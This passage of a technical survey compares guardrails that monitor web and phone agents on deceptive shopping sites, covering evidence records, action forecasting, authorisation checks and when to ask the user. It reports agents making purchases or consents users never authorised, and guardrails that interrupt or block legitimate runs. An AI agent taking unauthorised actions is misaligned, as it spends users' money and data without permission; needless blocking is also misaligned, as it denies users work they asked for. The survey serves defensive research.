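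The kept evidence includes findings that Veer has verified, changes that it has seen, and the actions that it has assessed and the agent has carried out. It also includes anomalies that Veer has not yet explained. A verified finding is a record with several parts: a claim, the evidence for it, the address and page element it came from, and a *dependency scope*, which identifies the part of the state that the claim depends on. In the laptop shop, the findings might look like this:

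| Finding | Source | Depends on | Expires when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cart contains only the laptop | Cart page | Contents of the cart | An item enters or leaves the cart |
| The protection box is unticked | Options page | Setting of that box | The box changes or the page resets it |
| Delivery is free | Delivery page | Address and delivery method | Either of them changes |

A finding becomes stale when the part of the state listed in the third column changes. For example, a new delivery address invalidates the finding about free delivery but not the one about the protection box. Veer distinguishes historical evidence from facts on the current page, so an old observation of an empty cart can't be mistaken for a new one.

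The guardrail has to decide which earlier findings each action cancels. If it cancels too few, it will rely on a fact that no longer holds. If it cancels all of them after every click, it will have to revisit the same pages repeatedly. On a site it doesn't know, it also has to guess which findings an action could affect. For example, changing the delivery method could add insurance to the order, though few customers would expect that.

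A stale finding can still help a guardrail detect changes. If the guardrail recorded a price of $829 and the cart now shows $859, it can't use the old price to justify the purchase, but it can compare the two and detect the change. Yang and colleagues ran 45 tests in which the price in the cart changed before the purchase. The unwanted outcome occurred in 39 of the unprotected runs and in none of those with Veer. None of the 45 runs with Veer completed the task either, because the test defines no safe way to finish once the price has changed.

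These results don't show that Veer's memory prevented the harm. Yang and colleagues also tested a simpler defence that examines only the current page and passes a warning to the base agent. Just one of its 45 runs ended in the unwanted outcome. The base agent keeps its own history, so a warning may have been enough to make it compare the two prices.

### A check that outlives its subject

A correct record can still mislead, as in the passport example that Alglave and Cousot use throughout their paper. The app has recorded that Oma chose the right renewal route, that her picture and form passed their checks, and that she confirmed the draft. It is now allowed to mark the draft as ready. Oma then edits a required field, so the record describes an earlier version of the draft.

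The message that the form passed is still in the app's context, and it is still true of the earlier draft. A model that searches its context for a successful check will find that message, but it isn't evidence that the new draft would pass, because nobody has checked the new draft.

In Alglave and Cousot's rule, a *witness* is a recorded event that supports a claim, and it is current as long as no later event in the record invalidates it. The evidence for a claim is stale if a later event has invalidated one of its witnesses and no current witness has taken its place. Stale evidence differs from missing evidence, where the record never contained a witness for the claim.

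In the worked example, the app proposes to mark the edited draft as ready and cites the four old records. The safeguard rejects the proposal because the evidence about the form is stale. To proceed, the app would have to check the new draft and ask Oma to confirm it again. The safeguard would still reject the proposal if the app restated the old result more confidently or copied it into a summary.

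The rule is stricter than a ban on acting against the evidence. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026), an essay on applying ideas from programming languages to agents, describes a rule that an agent must not act on a belief once later evidence has contradicted it. Under that rule alone, the old check could still count after Oma's edit, because the new draft may also be complete and so the edit contradicts nothing. The essay also describes a rule that every belief behind an action must follow from the agent's observable history, which is closer to what the passport app needs.

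Evidence can expire correctly only if someone has specified which events invalidate which claims. For the passport app, a developer can list these events: editing the form, replacing the picture, changing the route or withdrawing the confirmation. A general browser guardrail has no such list for each shop, so it has to infer the scope of its findings from the page.

The record must also include any event that invalidates a finding. If the shop's server adds the warranty after the guardrail has read the cart and the record omits this change, the finding that the cart contains only the laptop still looks current. Barke and Murali point out that the same run can produce different event logs, and a rule may hold in one log and fail in another. One log might record the warranty when the shop added it, and another when the cart page first displayed it. A check made between those two moments counts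 as current in the first log, where no later event invalidates it, and as stale in the second, where the warranty appears after the check.

It is therefore reasonable for a guardrail to read the cart again shortly before a commit action, even if it has recorded no change. The page may still change between this check and the click, so the guardrail should check again at the moment it dispatches the click.

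### How much the record is worth

When Yang and colleagues removed Veer's stored evidence, safe task completion on the single-pattern configurations fell from 85.2% to 77.3%. In that test, the guardrail still had access to the current page, and the base agent still had its own history.

Most of the loss came from tasks the agent no longer finished, and little came from added harm. A guardrail that no longer has a record of why an option is acceptable may block it or investigate it again. Yang and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison on the configurations with several dark patterns, where the guardrail may need to keep more facts from page to page.

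Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect on phones. Their guardrail, MobileGrail, receives the current screen, its accessibility tree and up to three preceding steps. This limit saves memory and time, but the information needed to judge an action often appeared earlier. In their example, the user asks the agent to transfer money to a number in a WhatsApp chat, which the agent reads at the second step. The agent selects a different recipient at the sixth step and confirms the transfer at the ninth. By then, the chat is no longer in the guardrail's input, and the payment screen alone can't show that the recipient is wrong.

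MobileGrail therefore carries a short written record from step to step, which Zhang and colleagues call a *recurrent task state*. One part lists what the user authorised, including details that the agent had to look up, such as the number in the chat. A second part lists instructions that came from the screen and actions that conflict with the authorisation, keeping both separate from what the user wants. A third part lists the operations that the agent has completed. Without this third part, the guardrail might not detect that the agent is about to repeat a payment that the user authorised only once.

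The first two parts form the *task context*, and the third is the *execution progress*. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of the guardrail with different parts missing and tested them on recorded runs. They also tested them on 35 pairs of steps in which the agent takes the same action, once with the user's authorisation and once without it. A guardrail gets a pair right only if it allows the authorised action and blocks the unauthorised one.

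| What the guardrail carries forward | Violations blocked | Benign runs interrupted | Pairs judged correctly, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task context and execution progress | 82.8% | 20.5% | 22 |
| Task context only | 80.7% | 25.2% | 18 |
| Free-form summary and execution progress | 77.6% | 23.8% | 18 |
| Execution progress only | 73.1% | 31.9% | 7 |
| Nothing | 72.8% | 35.7% | 7 |

Without the task context, the guardrail missed more violations and interrupted more legitimate runs. It could no longer use the user's authorisation and had to rely more on how the action looked, which is the same in both halves of a pair. Removing only the execution progress had smaller effects, which may be due to chance.

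The comparison with a free-form summary suggests that the record's format matters, as well as having a record at all. With the summary, outputs were 60% longer, but the guardrail blocked fewer violations. A free-form summary can blur whether a request came from the user or from a message on the screen, while MobileGrail's separate lists keep the two apart.

Several differences could explain why memory mattered more here than in Veer's tests. MobileGrail's model has only about two billion parameters and doesn't receive the base agent's reasoning or instructions. Zhang and colleagues also built their pairs so that the action itself gives no clue. On many shopping sites, the cart page repeats the important facts just before payment.

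Veer attaches a source and a scope to each finding, so a program can check where the finding came from. MobileGrail's model instead rewrites the task context at every step from the previous version and the current interaction. If it copies a recipient's number wrongly, the next step starts from the wrong number, and the guardrail can't directly correct it once the original screen has left the window. But this design keeps the record compact enough for a phone, and private screens don't have to go to a remote server.

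### A ledger of hidden rules

A record of past observations doesn't help with a side effect that the application never reported. But when an action always has the same hidden effect, a system can learn the rule. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in E-Ledger, which supervises agents that work on company records by calling software tools instead of using a browser.

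In one example, the agent assigns a piece of equipment to an employee called Alice. The tool reports success, but the company's software also changes the equipment's priority without notifying the agent. A later transfer then breaks company policy, even though it appears to be allowed based on every value the agent has seen.

E-Ledger keeps a *dynamic* record of the current task's facts and the evidence for them, much like Veer's findings. It also keeps a *static* record of rules of the form "if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and condition *c* holds, the state changes by Δ*s*". With the right rule, the system can update the equipment's priority in its own record as soon as the agent assigns it, even though the tool's reply doesn't mention the change.

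The static record starts empty. After a training run, a model looks for values that changed without an apparent cause and proposes rules that link the changes to earlier actions that might explain them. A second model tests each rule by carrying out chosen actions in a fresh copy of the environment. Only the rules that the evidence supports enter the record.

This testing corrected some plausible mistakes. In one case, the software first appeared to raise the cost of items above $10,000, but tests with cheaper items showed that it changed the cost whenever the agent created a record. The system ran 64 such checks across four language models. It accepted 50 of the proposed rules unchanged and eight after revision, and left six unresolved.

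With one of the models, E-Ledger safely completed 15 of the 20 benchmark tasks (75%). It safely completed eight (40%) without the static record and 13 (65%) without the dynamic record. The seven-task difference for the static record is large for a test set of this size, but the two-task difference for the dynamic record could easily be chance.

For a browser guardrail, the most useful part of the idea is a memory of how a particular site behaves. After several visits, the guardrail might learn that a shop adds a warranty whenever a laptop is added to the cart. It could then check for the warranty at once and treat any earlier finding about the cart as expired. It would use the rule to choose where to look, but would still rely on the current cart to determine whether the warranty is there.

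The testing step is much harder to apply to a real shop. Gao and colleagues can restart their environment and repeat an action with different values, but a guardrail can't reset a shop that someone else runs, or place ten orders to find out which ones start a membership. During training, their system also receives feedback from the benchmark's evaluator, which a real shop doesn't provide. A shop can also change its software overnight, so learned rules need expiry dates, just as observations do.

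### Looking for more evidence

When the current page and the record don't answer a question, the guardrail can *probe* the application, that is, act in the browser to get evidence. It might scroll to the bottom of the order, expand the terms of an offer or open the cart. Similarly, E-Ledger's approval program can request a missing fact or call for a probe before it decides whether to permit or block an action.

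Veer starts a probe from a specific claim that it can't settle. Its request includes the claim and whether it concerns the proposed action or a later one, which helps to avoid needless searching. For example, if the agent proposes to open the checkout page, and only a separate Pay button will place the order, Veer needn't settle every question about payment yet. Veer can also request historical evidence, which may already be in its record.

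In Yang and colleagues' tests, Veer could use up to eight browser actions of its own to search for evidence in each run. The base agent had a separate limit of 30 actions on TrickyArena and 15 on WebDecept, a set of simulated shopping tasks. Reading the current page does not count toward Veer's limit. Veer may try to settle any one claim up to twice, with no more than eight attempts in total. It may also make one visual reassessment each time it evaluates a proposal.

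The eight actions also have to cover corrections, such as removing an unwanted item. The longest corrections that Veer planned on the 88 single-pattern configurations took four steps, which would leave four actions for collecting evidence. If the guardrail uses too many actions on probes, it could detect a problem but have too few left to fix it. Yang and colleagues don't report how results change with the budget, so the choice of eight is hard to judge.

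A probe can also change the state it is meant to check. Opening a cart is usually harmless, but opening an email may mark it as read, and selecting a seat on a ticket site may reserve it for ten minutes. Going back from a payment page may empty a form or re-tick a box the agent had unticked. By convention, following an ordinary link should only fetch information, but the browser doesn't enforce this.

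Yang and colleagues recognise the same danger in corrections. Veer plans a full correction before it changes anything, because trying out clicks on the live site would alter the state it is planning for. Probes need similar care. A guardrail can start with its own record and the parts of the page it has already received, then scroll, and only then open other pages. Using a second browser tab leaves the payment page in place, but the two tabs normally share a login and often a cart, so an action in one may affect the other.

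After a probe, the guardrail should check whether its earlier findings still hold. For example, if opening the delivery options to read the prices makes the shop select express delivery, the total the guardrail read earlier is out of date. Some questions have no safe probe. If the final price appears only after a click on "Continue", and that click might also place the order, the guardrail can't check the price without risking the purchase.

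## Judging what an action would do and whether the user allowed it

Once a guardrail has gathered its evidence, it must determine what the proposed action would do if the site received it now, and whether the user's instruction permits all of that. In the laptop shop, it might find that clicking Checkout would buy the laptop and a two-year warranty for $878. It must then check whether the user asked for both.

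What clicking Checkout would buy depends on the shop and the cart, while what the user permitted depends only on the instruction. A guardrail that checks only consequences will treat every purchase as dangerous, including those the user ordered. One that checks only whether an action helps the task will allow the agent to click Checkout when the user asked for a laptop, even if the cart also contains a warranty they didn't ask for.

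### Rating actions by severity

*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to judge what an action would do. Trained annotators explored 193 real websites and assigned each of 4,939 actions one of three risk levels.

| Level | Effect of the action | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nothing lasting, and the user can undo it at once | Opening a link, typing a review without submitting it |
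| Low | Minor, reversible effects on this user alone | Adding an item to the cart, logging out |
| High | Serious or irreversible effects, possibly on other people, or legal, financial or ethical risk | Sending an email, deleting an account |

To avoid causing harm, the annotators carried out an action only if they couldn't determine its level any other way. Many labels therefore record what a careful person expected to happen rather than what the site did.

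The guardrail model receives the page, the proposed action and the definitions of the levels, and returns a level. In the text-only version, it receives the page as an accessibility tree and the action as a snippet of the page's code. In the multimodal version, it receives a screenshot with a box around the target. Zheng and colleagues tested existing models in both versions, then fine-tuned (further trained) small ones on 1,982 of the labelled actions and kept the rest for four tests. The results below are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that takes screenshots as input, before and after fine-tuning.

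| Source of the test actions | Actions | Correct level | High-risk actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites seen in training | 495 | 39.0% → 86.7% | 20.2% → 83.2% |
| New sites of a familiar kind | 650 | 42.8% → 87.8% | 21.1% → 90.2% |
| Rarely visited sites | 143 | 26.6% → 84.6% | 14.0% → 86.0% |
| New kinds of site (social and entertainment) | 1,669 | 38.3% → 75.2% | 22.3% → 66.8% |

Fine-tuning helped a great deal, but the model still missed a third of high-risk actions on new kinds of site. Zheng and colleagues consider missing even one in 20 unacceptable when money or legal commitments are at stake.

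Before fine-tuning, the text-only model was more accurate than the screenshot model of the same size on three of the four tests. After fine-tuning, the screenshot model was more accurate on all four, although the two caught similar shares of the high-risk actions.

In one error, a model rated a Checkout button on a booking site high-risk, apparently because of its label, but the button only led to the next step. The same rating would be correct in the laptop shop, where Checkout charges the card at once. In another case, a model overrated the risk of ticking a privacy acknowledgement in a passport application, although nothing takes effect until the applicant submits the form.

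A severity rating can't show whether the user allowed an action, because the model never receives the user's task. Checkout in the laptop shop is high-risk with or without the warranty, so the order the user wanted gets the same rating as the one they didn't. A newsletter subscription is minor and easy to cancel, so it would probably be rated low-risk even if the user never agreed to it.

The strongest models that Zheng and colleagues tested without fine-tuning, such as GPT-4o and o3, got about 60% of the levels right. Newer models have since replaced them and may do better. Later guardrails take the user's task as an input and describe the consequence in words, whereas the fine-tuned WebGuard models return only a label. A label may be enough to stop an order, but it doesn't identify the warranty as the item to remove.

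### Forecasting the next state

Zheng and colleagues suggested that better guardrails may need a *world model*, which predicts how an action will change its environment. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail around one in *SafePred*. Their world model is a language model that receives the current screen, the proposed action, the user's task, a set of safety policies, up to seven recent steps and the agent's current plan.

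This model works through three stages in a single prompt. It first predicts the immediate change on the screen, such as a dialog that will open, and the longer-term effect on the task, such as an obstacle the agent couldn't undo. It then lists the policies the action would violate. If it finds any violations, it writes advice for the agent. A fixed rule turns the violations into a risk score, and an action that scores above a threshold goes back to the agent for revision.

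The long-term forecast is a general judgement about where the action leads. Chen and colleagues decided against simulating each future screen because errors build up from step to step and an attacker can change the environment at any point. In their example, an agent upgrades a computer's main Python installation to get one project running. The upgrade looks harmless on the screen, but other programs need the old version.

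Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on 100 tasks from OS-Harm and on WASP, a benchmark in which web agents encounter planted instructions. GPT-4o was the agent, and Qwen3-Max, a model from a different company, made the forecasts. They mainly compared SafePred with *HarmonyGuard* (2025), an earlier system by some of the same researchers, which checks actions against policies without forecasting.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed policy | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed policy | WASP: completed task |
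|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| *HarmonyGuard* | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

On OS-Harm, SafePred used almost twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the unprotected agent and took about three times as long.

These totals don't show that long-range forecasting works. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risks. The agent followed policy in 41 of them without protection and in all 44 with SafePred, a gain of three tasks. They report that the agent completed 35% of these tasks with SafePred, but this appears to repeat the figure for all 100 tasks. Their other results imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred and 10 without it.

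Forecasting also made little difference when the guardrails only had to label recorded WASP steps as safe or unsafe. SafePred labelled 90.6% correctly and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. A smaller forecaster, SafePred-8B, followed policy in 94% of the OS-Harm tasks, but its training examples came from the same benchmark, so it might do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

*SeerGuard* (2026) applies forecasting to phone apps. It screens the user's instruction for malicious intent before the agent starts. If the instruction passes, a world model predicts what each proposed action would mean and what state the app would be in afterwards. The guardrail looks for ten categories of risk, including malicious use, harmful content and prompt injection (instructions planted in what the agent reads). As the paper defines it, the check on each action uses the current screen and the action, but not the user's instruction.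 Such a check could predict that a tap will send $200 to Bob, but it could not detect that the user meant to send the money to Alice.

### Do forecasts make agents safer?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three arrangements. The agent either worked without forecasts, could consult them if it wished, or had to get each action past a veto based on them. The tests used digital workflows with access rules and simulated household tasks, not websites. On the workflows, the scores out of 100 were:

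| Agent's model | Safety: no forecast | Safety: optional forecast | Safety: veto | Completion: no forecast | Completion: veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The veto raised every model's safety score, but it used 6.3 times as many tokens, and three of the four models completed less of their work. On the household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful rose for one model and fell for the other three.

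Optional forecasts were less useful. The agents consulted them in fewer than half of the workflow runs, and some took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of an action they had already prepared.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced the explanation attached to each forecast with unrelated text, but kept the risk judgement that drives the veto. With Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score rose by 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5. This suggests that the safety came from the veto, while the explanation helped the agent find another way to finish.

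With the risk judgements reversed, the safety score was even higher, at 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7, probably because most proposed actions are harmless and a reversed veto stops nearly all work.

Forecasts also became less reliable further ahead, and several models caught a much smaller share of the risks in later actions than in the current one. This matters less for a guardrail that checks every action, because it can examine each later action when the agent proposes it. The guardrail still has to predict accurately what the current action will do.

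### What other sites can teach about this one

A forecaster learns about shops from its training data, which usually won't include how the current shop works internally. It can still learn common patterns that help it decide where to look, for example that electronics shops often sell warranties.

These patterns don't show what this shop's server will do. Suppose Checkout opens a payment page in nine shops out of ten and charges the stored card immediately in the tenth, and the shops' pages look alike. A forecaster that always predicts a payment page is right 90% of the time but wrong in every shop that charges immediately.

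Trying an action can show its effects more reliably than forecasting them. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues executed each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and used the result to decide whether to veto it. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with forecasts, because the agent still broke rules later in the run. A buyer's guardrail also can't use this method on someone else's online shop, because it has no copy of the shop to test in.

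Veer also uses a language model to predict the consequence, but it then checks the prediction against what it has observed. The model lists the *commitments* the action would create, such as a purchase, a subscription or consent to share data. For each one, it records the state before and after the action, what would trigger the change, the supporting evidence and whether the user could reverse it. If a claim about cause and effect lacks support, the verdict can remain uncertain.

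### Why Save includes the boxes nobody touched

Suppose the user asks the agent to change the delivery address in a new shop account. The form also has a box labelled "Share my purchase history with partners", which the shop has already ticked. The agent types the address and proposes to press Save.

Pressing Save leaves the box ticked, so comparing the visible boxes before and after the click would show no difference. But the browser sends the ticked box to the server along with the new address, and the shop then has consent to share the data. It had no consent before the click and would not have gained it if the agent had left the page without saving. The consent is a consequence of pressing Save, even though the agent never touched the box.

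The same reasoning applies to an empty box labelled "Tick here if you do not want our offers". If the agent leaves it empty and presses Save, the shop can treat the user as having agreed to the offers. Yang and colleagues instruct Veer's model to include the effects of keeping a preselected setting and of not opting out. The instruction also names buttons that often have such effects, including Save, Accept, Continue, Checkout and Done.

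A box may also be ticked because the user chose to share the data last year, in which case the server already has the consent and clicking Save changes nothing. This form can look identical to one where the shop ticked the box by default. A guardrail that treats every tick as a new commitment may interfere with a choice the user made, but one that treats every tick as the user's own will let the shop's defaults through. A record of earlier visits, or evidence that the account is new, can help distinguish the two cases.

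### The authorisation record

For the permission question, Veer builds a record from the user's instruction before it assesses any action. With "buy this laptop, spend at most $900", the record would look roughly like this:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Lasting outcomes the user authorised | "buy this laptop" |
| Limits | "spend at most $900" |
| Information the user asked for | None |
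| Places to put results | None |
| Does the task explicitly request a lasting outcome? | Yes |

A language model extracts the entries, and every authorisation and limit must quote the instruction. Veer checks the quotations and discards any entry whose quoted words aren't in the instruction, such as a wish to "protect the purchase" that the model made up. Veer never treats a missing entry as permission.

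The check confirms that the user wrote the quoted words, but not that the model understood them. A model could accurately quote "buy this laptop" to support an entry for a bundle of a laptop and a bag.

When the product page shows that "this laptop" is a particular $829 model, Veer links the user's words to that fact but does not change the permissions in the record.

The distinction between lasting outcomes and information matters even for tasks that involve no purchase. In one of Yang and colleagues' test runs, the user wanted a laptop's description, and the base agent proposed to accept the site's cookies. Veer intervened because nothing in the task authorised that consent and the agent could read the description without giving it.

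The record can't list everything a purchase requires. Someone who orders a laptop expects to give the shop an address and perhaps to pay sales tax, but the instruction mentions neither. Veer's model must not infer permission for "unrelated material consequences", but it can infer permission for effects that the purchase needs. Deciding which effects are unrelated takes judgement.

### Three verdicts on the laptop

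Veer's model predicts the consequence and judges its authorisation in separate fields of one structured answer. The verdict is *authorised* if the instruction covers every predicted commitment, *unauthorised* if it fails to cover at least one, and *uncertain* if the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Veer then releases the action, tries to correct the page or looks for more evidence, respectively. Here is how these definitions apply to a click on Checkout:

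| Instruction | Evidence before the click | Consequence of the click | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy this laptop, spend at most $900" | The cart lists only the laptop | Buys the laptop for $829 | Authorised |
| "Buy this laptop, spend at most $900" | The cart lists the laptop and the warranty | Buys both for $878 | Unauthorised |
| "Buy this laptop, spend at most $900" | The warranty switch looks off, but the accessibility tree lists it as on | Buys the laptop and perhaps the warranty | Uncertain |
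| "Get me a good laptop" | The cart lists only the laptop | Buys the laptop for $829 | Uncertain |
| "Find me a good laptop" | The cart lists only the laptop | Buys the laptop for $829 | Unauthorised |

The two uncertain cases need different remedies. With the conflicting switch, the user's instruction is clear but the state isn't, so the guardrail can open the order summary and look for the warranty.

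If a user says "get me a good laptop" and it is clear that the agent's next click will buy one for $829, it is still unclear whether the user allowed the purchase. "Get" may mean "order" or "find", and "good" doesn't specify a model or a price. Reading more of the shop's site can't settle what the user meant. A "customer favourite" badge may be evidence that the laptop is good, but not that the user is willing to spend $829. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with too little detail can leave verdicts uncertain.

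Many people who tell an assistant "get me a good laptop" want it to choose and order one, and would find a refusal annoying. But a guardrail that treats the instruction as permission to buy might also allow a $3,000 laptop. The guardrail can't work out a sensible price limit from the instruction, although the user could state one in a sentence.

A verdict on a vague task can still be certain. If the cart also contains the warranty, Checkout is unauthorised whether "get" means "order" or "find", because neither reading includes a warranty.

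### Judging by policy

*HarmonyGuard* starts from rules that apply to all tasks. Its Policy Agent extracts security rules from external regulatory documents, refines them and removes duplicates. Its Utility Agent checks the web agent's reasoning for violations of those rules and departures from the user's goal, and suggests corrections. The Utility Agent builds its context with a "second-order Markovian" strategy, which normally means looking back two steps, so it might not take into account a box that the web agent saw five pages earlier.

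Policies can cover dangers that users wouldn't think to mention, such as writing passwords into scripts. But a policy is a poor substitute for the user's permission. Buying a warranty the user didn't ask for is legal and usually harmless, so a general security rule is unlikely to forbid it.

The check against the user's goal may not catch the warranty either, because clicking Checkout does bring the agent closer to buying the laptop. SafePred has a similar policy against actions that are irrelevant or counterproductive to the task, and Checkout is neither. This may help explain why SafePred barely changed the rate of unwanted outcomes when Yang and colleagues ran it on deceptive sites. To check authorisation, a guardrail has to determine whether the user permitted each of the action's effects, even when the action serves the user's goal.

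HarmonyGuard's corrections could also interfere with the agent's tasks. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the agents with and without HarmonyGuard each followed policy in 41 of the 44 tasks with long-term risks, but the agent with HarmonyGuard completed only three of them, compared with 10 for the unprotected agent.

### Errors that the agent and the guardrail share

Because Veer uses the same model as the base agent, one misreading can affect both the proposed action and the verdict on it. If the model misreads a warranty switch as off when it is on, the agent may propose Checkout and the guardrail may allow it.

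The size of this problem depends on how often the agent and the guardrail are wrong together. If each overlooks the warranty on 10% of pages and their errors are independent, both miss it on 1% of pages. If their errors always fall on the same pages, both miss it on 10%, and the guardrail adds no protection against this mistake.

One result from Yang and colleagues' tests is consistent with this worry. In three tasks on a news site with a dark pattern labelled "Confusion", the unwanted outcome occurred in all three runs without a defence and in all three with each of the seven defences, including Veer. The base agent used the same model throughout, so a shared misreading is possible, but the page may also have lacked the necessary evidence. Three tasks are too few to tell which explanation is right.

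A guardrail can still help when it uses the same model as the agent. Yang and colleagues ran Veer this way in every combination of two agents, two models and three sets of tests, and safe task completion rose in all 12. A model can evidently catch some of its own mistakes when it has to list the consequences of a click instead of pursuing the task. These tests never paired an agent with a guardrail from another model family, so they don't show whether a different model would have caught more.

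Zhao and colleagues tested different pairings, with Qwen3.5-27B always as the agent. A veto based on forecasts from the same model raised the safety score by 8.3 points, compared with 2.7 for forecasts from Gemini-3.7-Flash and 3.7 for those from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent's score without forecasts varied by two points between the three comparisons, so part of the difference may be chance. The results show no sign that forecasts from a different model work better than the agent's own. But the tests measured compliance with access rules, so the results may not apply to errors from misreading a web page.

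Using a guardrail from a different model family might not make its errors independent of the agent's, since different companies train their models on much of the same web text. A different model may also be worse at the task. Testing this would require collecting pages that the agent misread and measuring how often each candidate guardrail misreads them too. Some parts of the judgement don't need a language model. For example, a program can check a quotation against the user's instruction, and it won't repeat the agent's misreading as long as it takes the instruction directly from the user's text.

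## Choosing the response: release, ask, block or correct the page

Once the guardrail has judged an action, it can release it, ask the user, block it, or change the page so that the same action becomes acceptable. If clicking Checkout buys only the laptop, the guardrail can release the click. If it is uncertain, or has found something the user didn't authorise, every response has a drawback. A question interrupts the user, a block may stop them from getting the laptop, and a correction requires more clicks on a live site.

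### When a question is worth asking

Let *p* be the chance that an action causes a harm the guardrail can't see, and let *H* be what that harm would cost the user. Releasing the action then has an expected loss of *p*·*H*. Asking costs the user *c* in time and attention, whether or not anything is wrong. If there is a harm, the user spots it with probability *d*, so asking reduces the expected loss to (1 − *d*)·*p*·*H*. Asking beats releasing only if

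*d*·*p*·*H* > *c*.

Blocking prevents the harm but also loses the task. If that loss costs the user *B*, blocking beats releasing only if

*p*·*H* > *B*.

Suppose clicking Checkout has a 0.2% chance of starting a membership (*p* = 0.002) that would cost the user $5,000 (*H*), and asking the user first costs $1 (*c*). Releasing the click has an expected loss of $10. If the user would spot the membership half the time (*d* = 0.5), asking prevents $5 of that loss for $1. At *d* = 0.05, asking prevents only $0.50, so it isn't worth the interruption. Blocking is better than releasing only if losing the purchase costs the user less than $10.

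These figures are illustrative. On an unfamiliar site, *p* is only a guess, and that guess can change which response is best. If *p* were 0.02, asking would be worthwhile even at *d* = 0.05.

The stakes matter as well as the likelihood. With the same *p* and a $49 warranty, the expected loss is about ten cents, so a question that costs $1 is never worth asking. A guardrail that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold would treat the warranty and the $5,000 membership alike. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, criticise such thresholds and have the agent weigh the expected benefit of an answer against the user's effort in giving it. In tests that included flight booking and online shopping, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the underlying idea to work by Lindley (1956) and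 Howard (1966).

The cost *c* also varies from question to question. It takes a user less effort to say whether they want a $49 warranty than to review the shop's terms. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how many questions an agent may ask and adds a penalty for demanding or poorly justified ones.

The cost rule suits only harms that the guardrail can neither confirm nor rule out. If the guardrail can see the warranty in the cart, *p* is 1 and *H* is $49, so the rule would release Checkout rather than block it whenever losing the purchase costs more than $49. But the user authorised only the laptop, and the guardrail has no authority to accept the warranty on their behalf to save the purchase. Even for uncertain harms, a guardrail that follows the rule is no longer sound, because it releases some actions that might be unacceptable.

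### What the user can add

A question helps most when the user has information that the guardrail lacks. If the instruction was "get me a good laptop", the user can easily say whether they want the agent to buy one. But if the doubt is about a hidden membership, the cart page doesn't show it to the user either. Unless they remember agreeing to the membership, they have no more information than the guardrail, so *d* is close to zero and asking them to confirm the order does little to reduce the risk.

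A more specific question may help. "Confirm this order?" draws the user's attention to a cart that looks fine, whereas "Have you ever agreed to a paid membership with this shop?" may remind them of an earlier agreement.

People also miss problems they could find. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible failure. They were often highly confident even when they missed these defects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of a computer-use agent. When people checked its work from a long list of steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

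Frequent questions can make this worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they're approving. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands.

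In Anthropic's tests, reported second-hand by the vendor blog Hyrax, human reviewers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands. These were programming commands, so the rates may not carry over to shopping. Anthropic also offers the automatic review as part of its product.

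If we use these rates for *d* in the $5,000 example, a question early in the session prevents $1.70 of expected loss and is worth its $1 cost. After 50 prompts, the same question prevents only $0.50. An unnecessary question therefore does harm beyond the interruption, because it may make the user less attentive to later ones.

### Supervising an agent on deceptive pages

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested human oversight in the browser more directly in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, published at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, and recruited 22 participants without telling them what the study was about. Each participant completed eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent Operator on the other eight.

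The participants supervised recordings of Operator, not live runs. They could pause the video, let it keep playing to show approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

Tang and colleagues write that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results table shows higher avoidance in ten, the same in four and lower in two. Each rate comes from about 11 people, so small differences could easily be due to chance.

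In an earlier phase of the study, Operator had worked through the same sites alone. It avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user on the other five. On the 11 sites, some of the improvement under supervision may therefore be due to Operator's own choices. The other five show more clearly what people do when the decision reaches them:

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
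|---|---|---|
| Trick question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Harmful default setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Supervision seems to have helped most with trick questions and defaults, where the problem was a setting the user could change. When the dark pattern hid information, two thirds of supervisors still fell for it.

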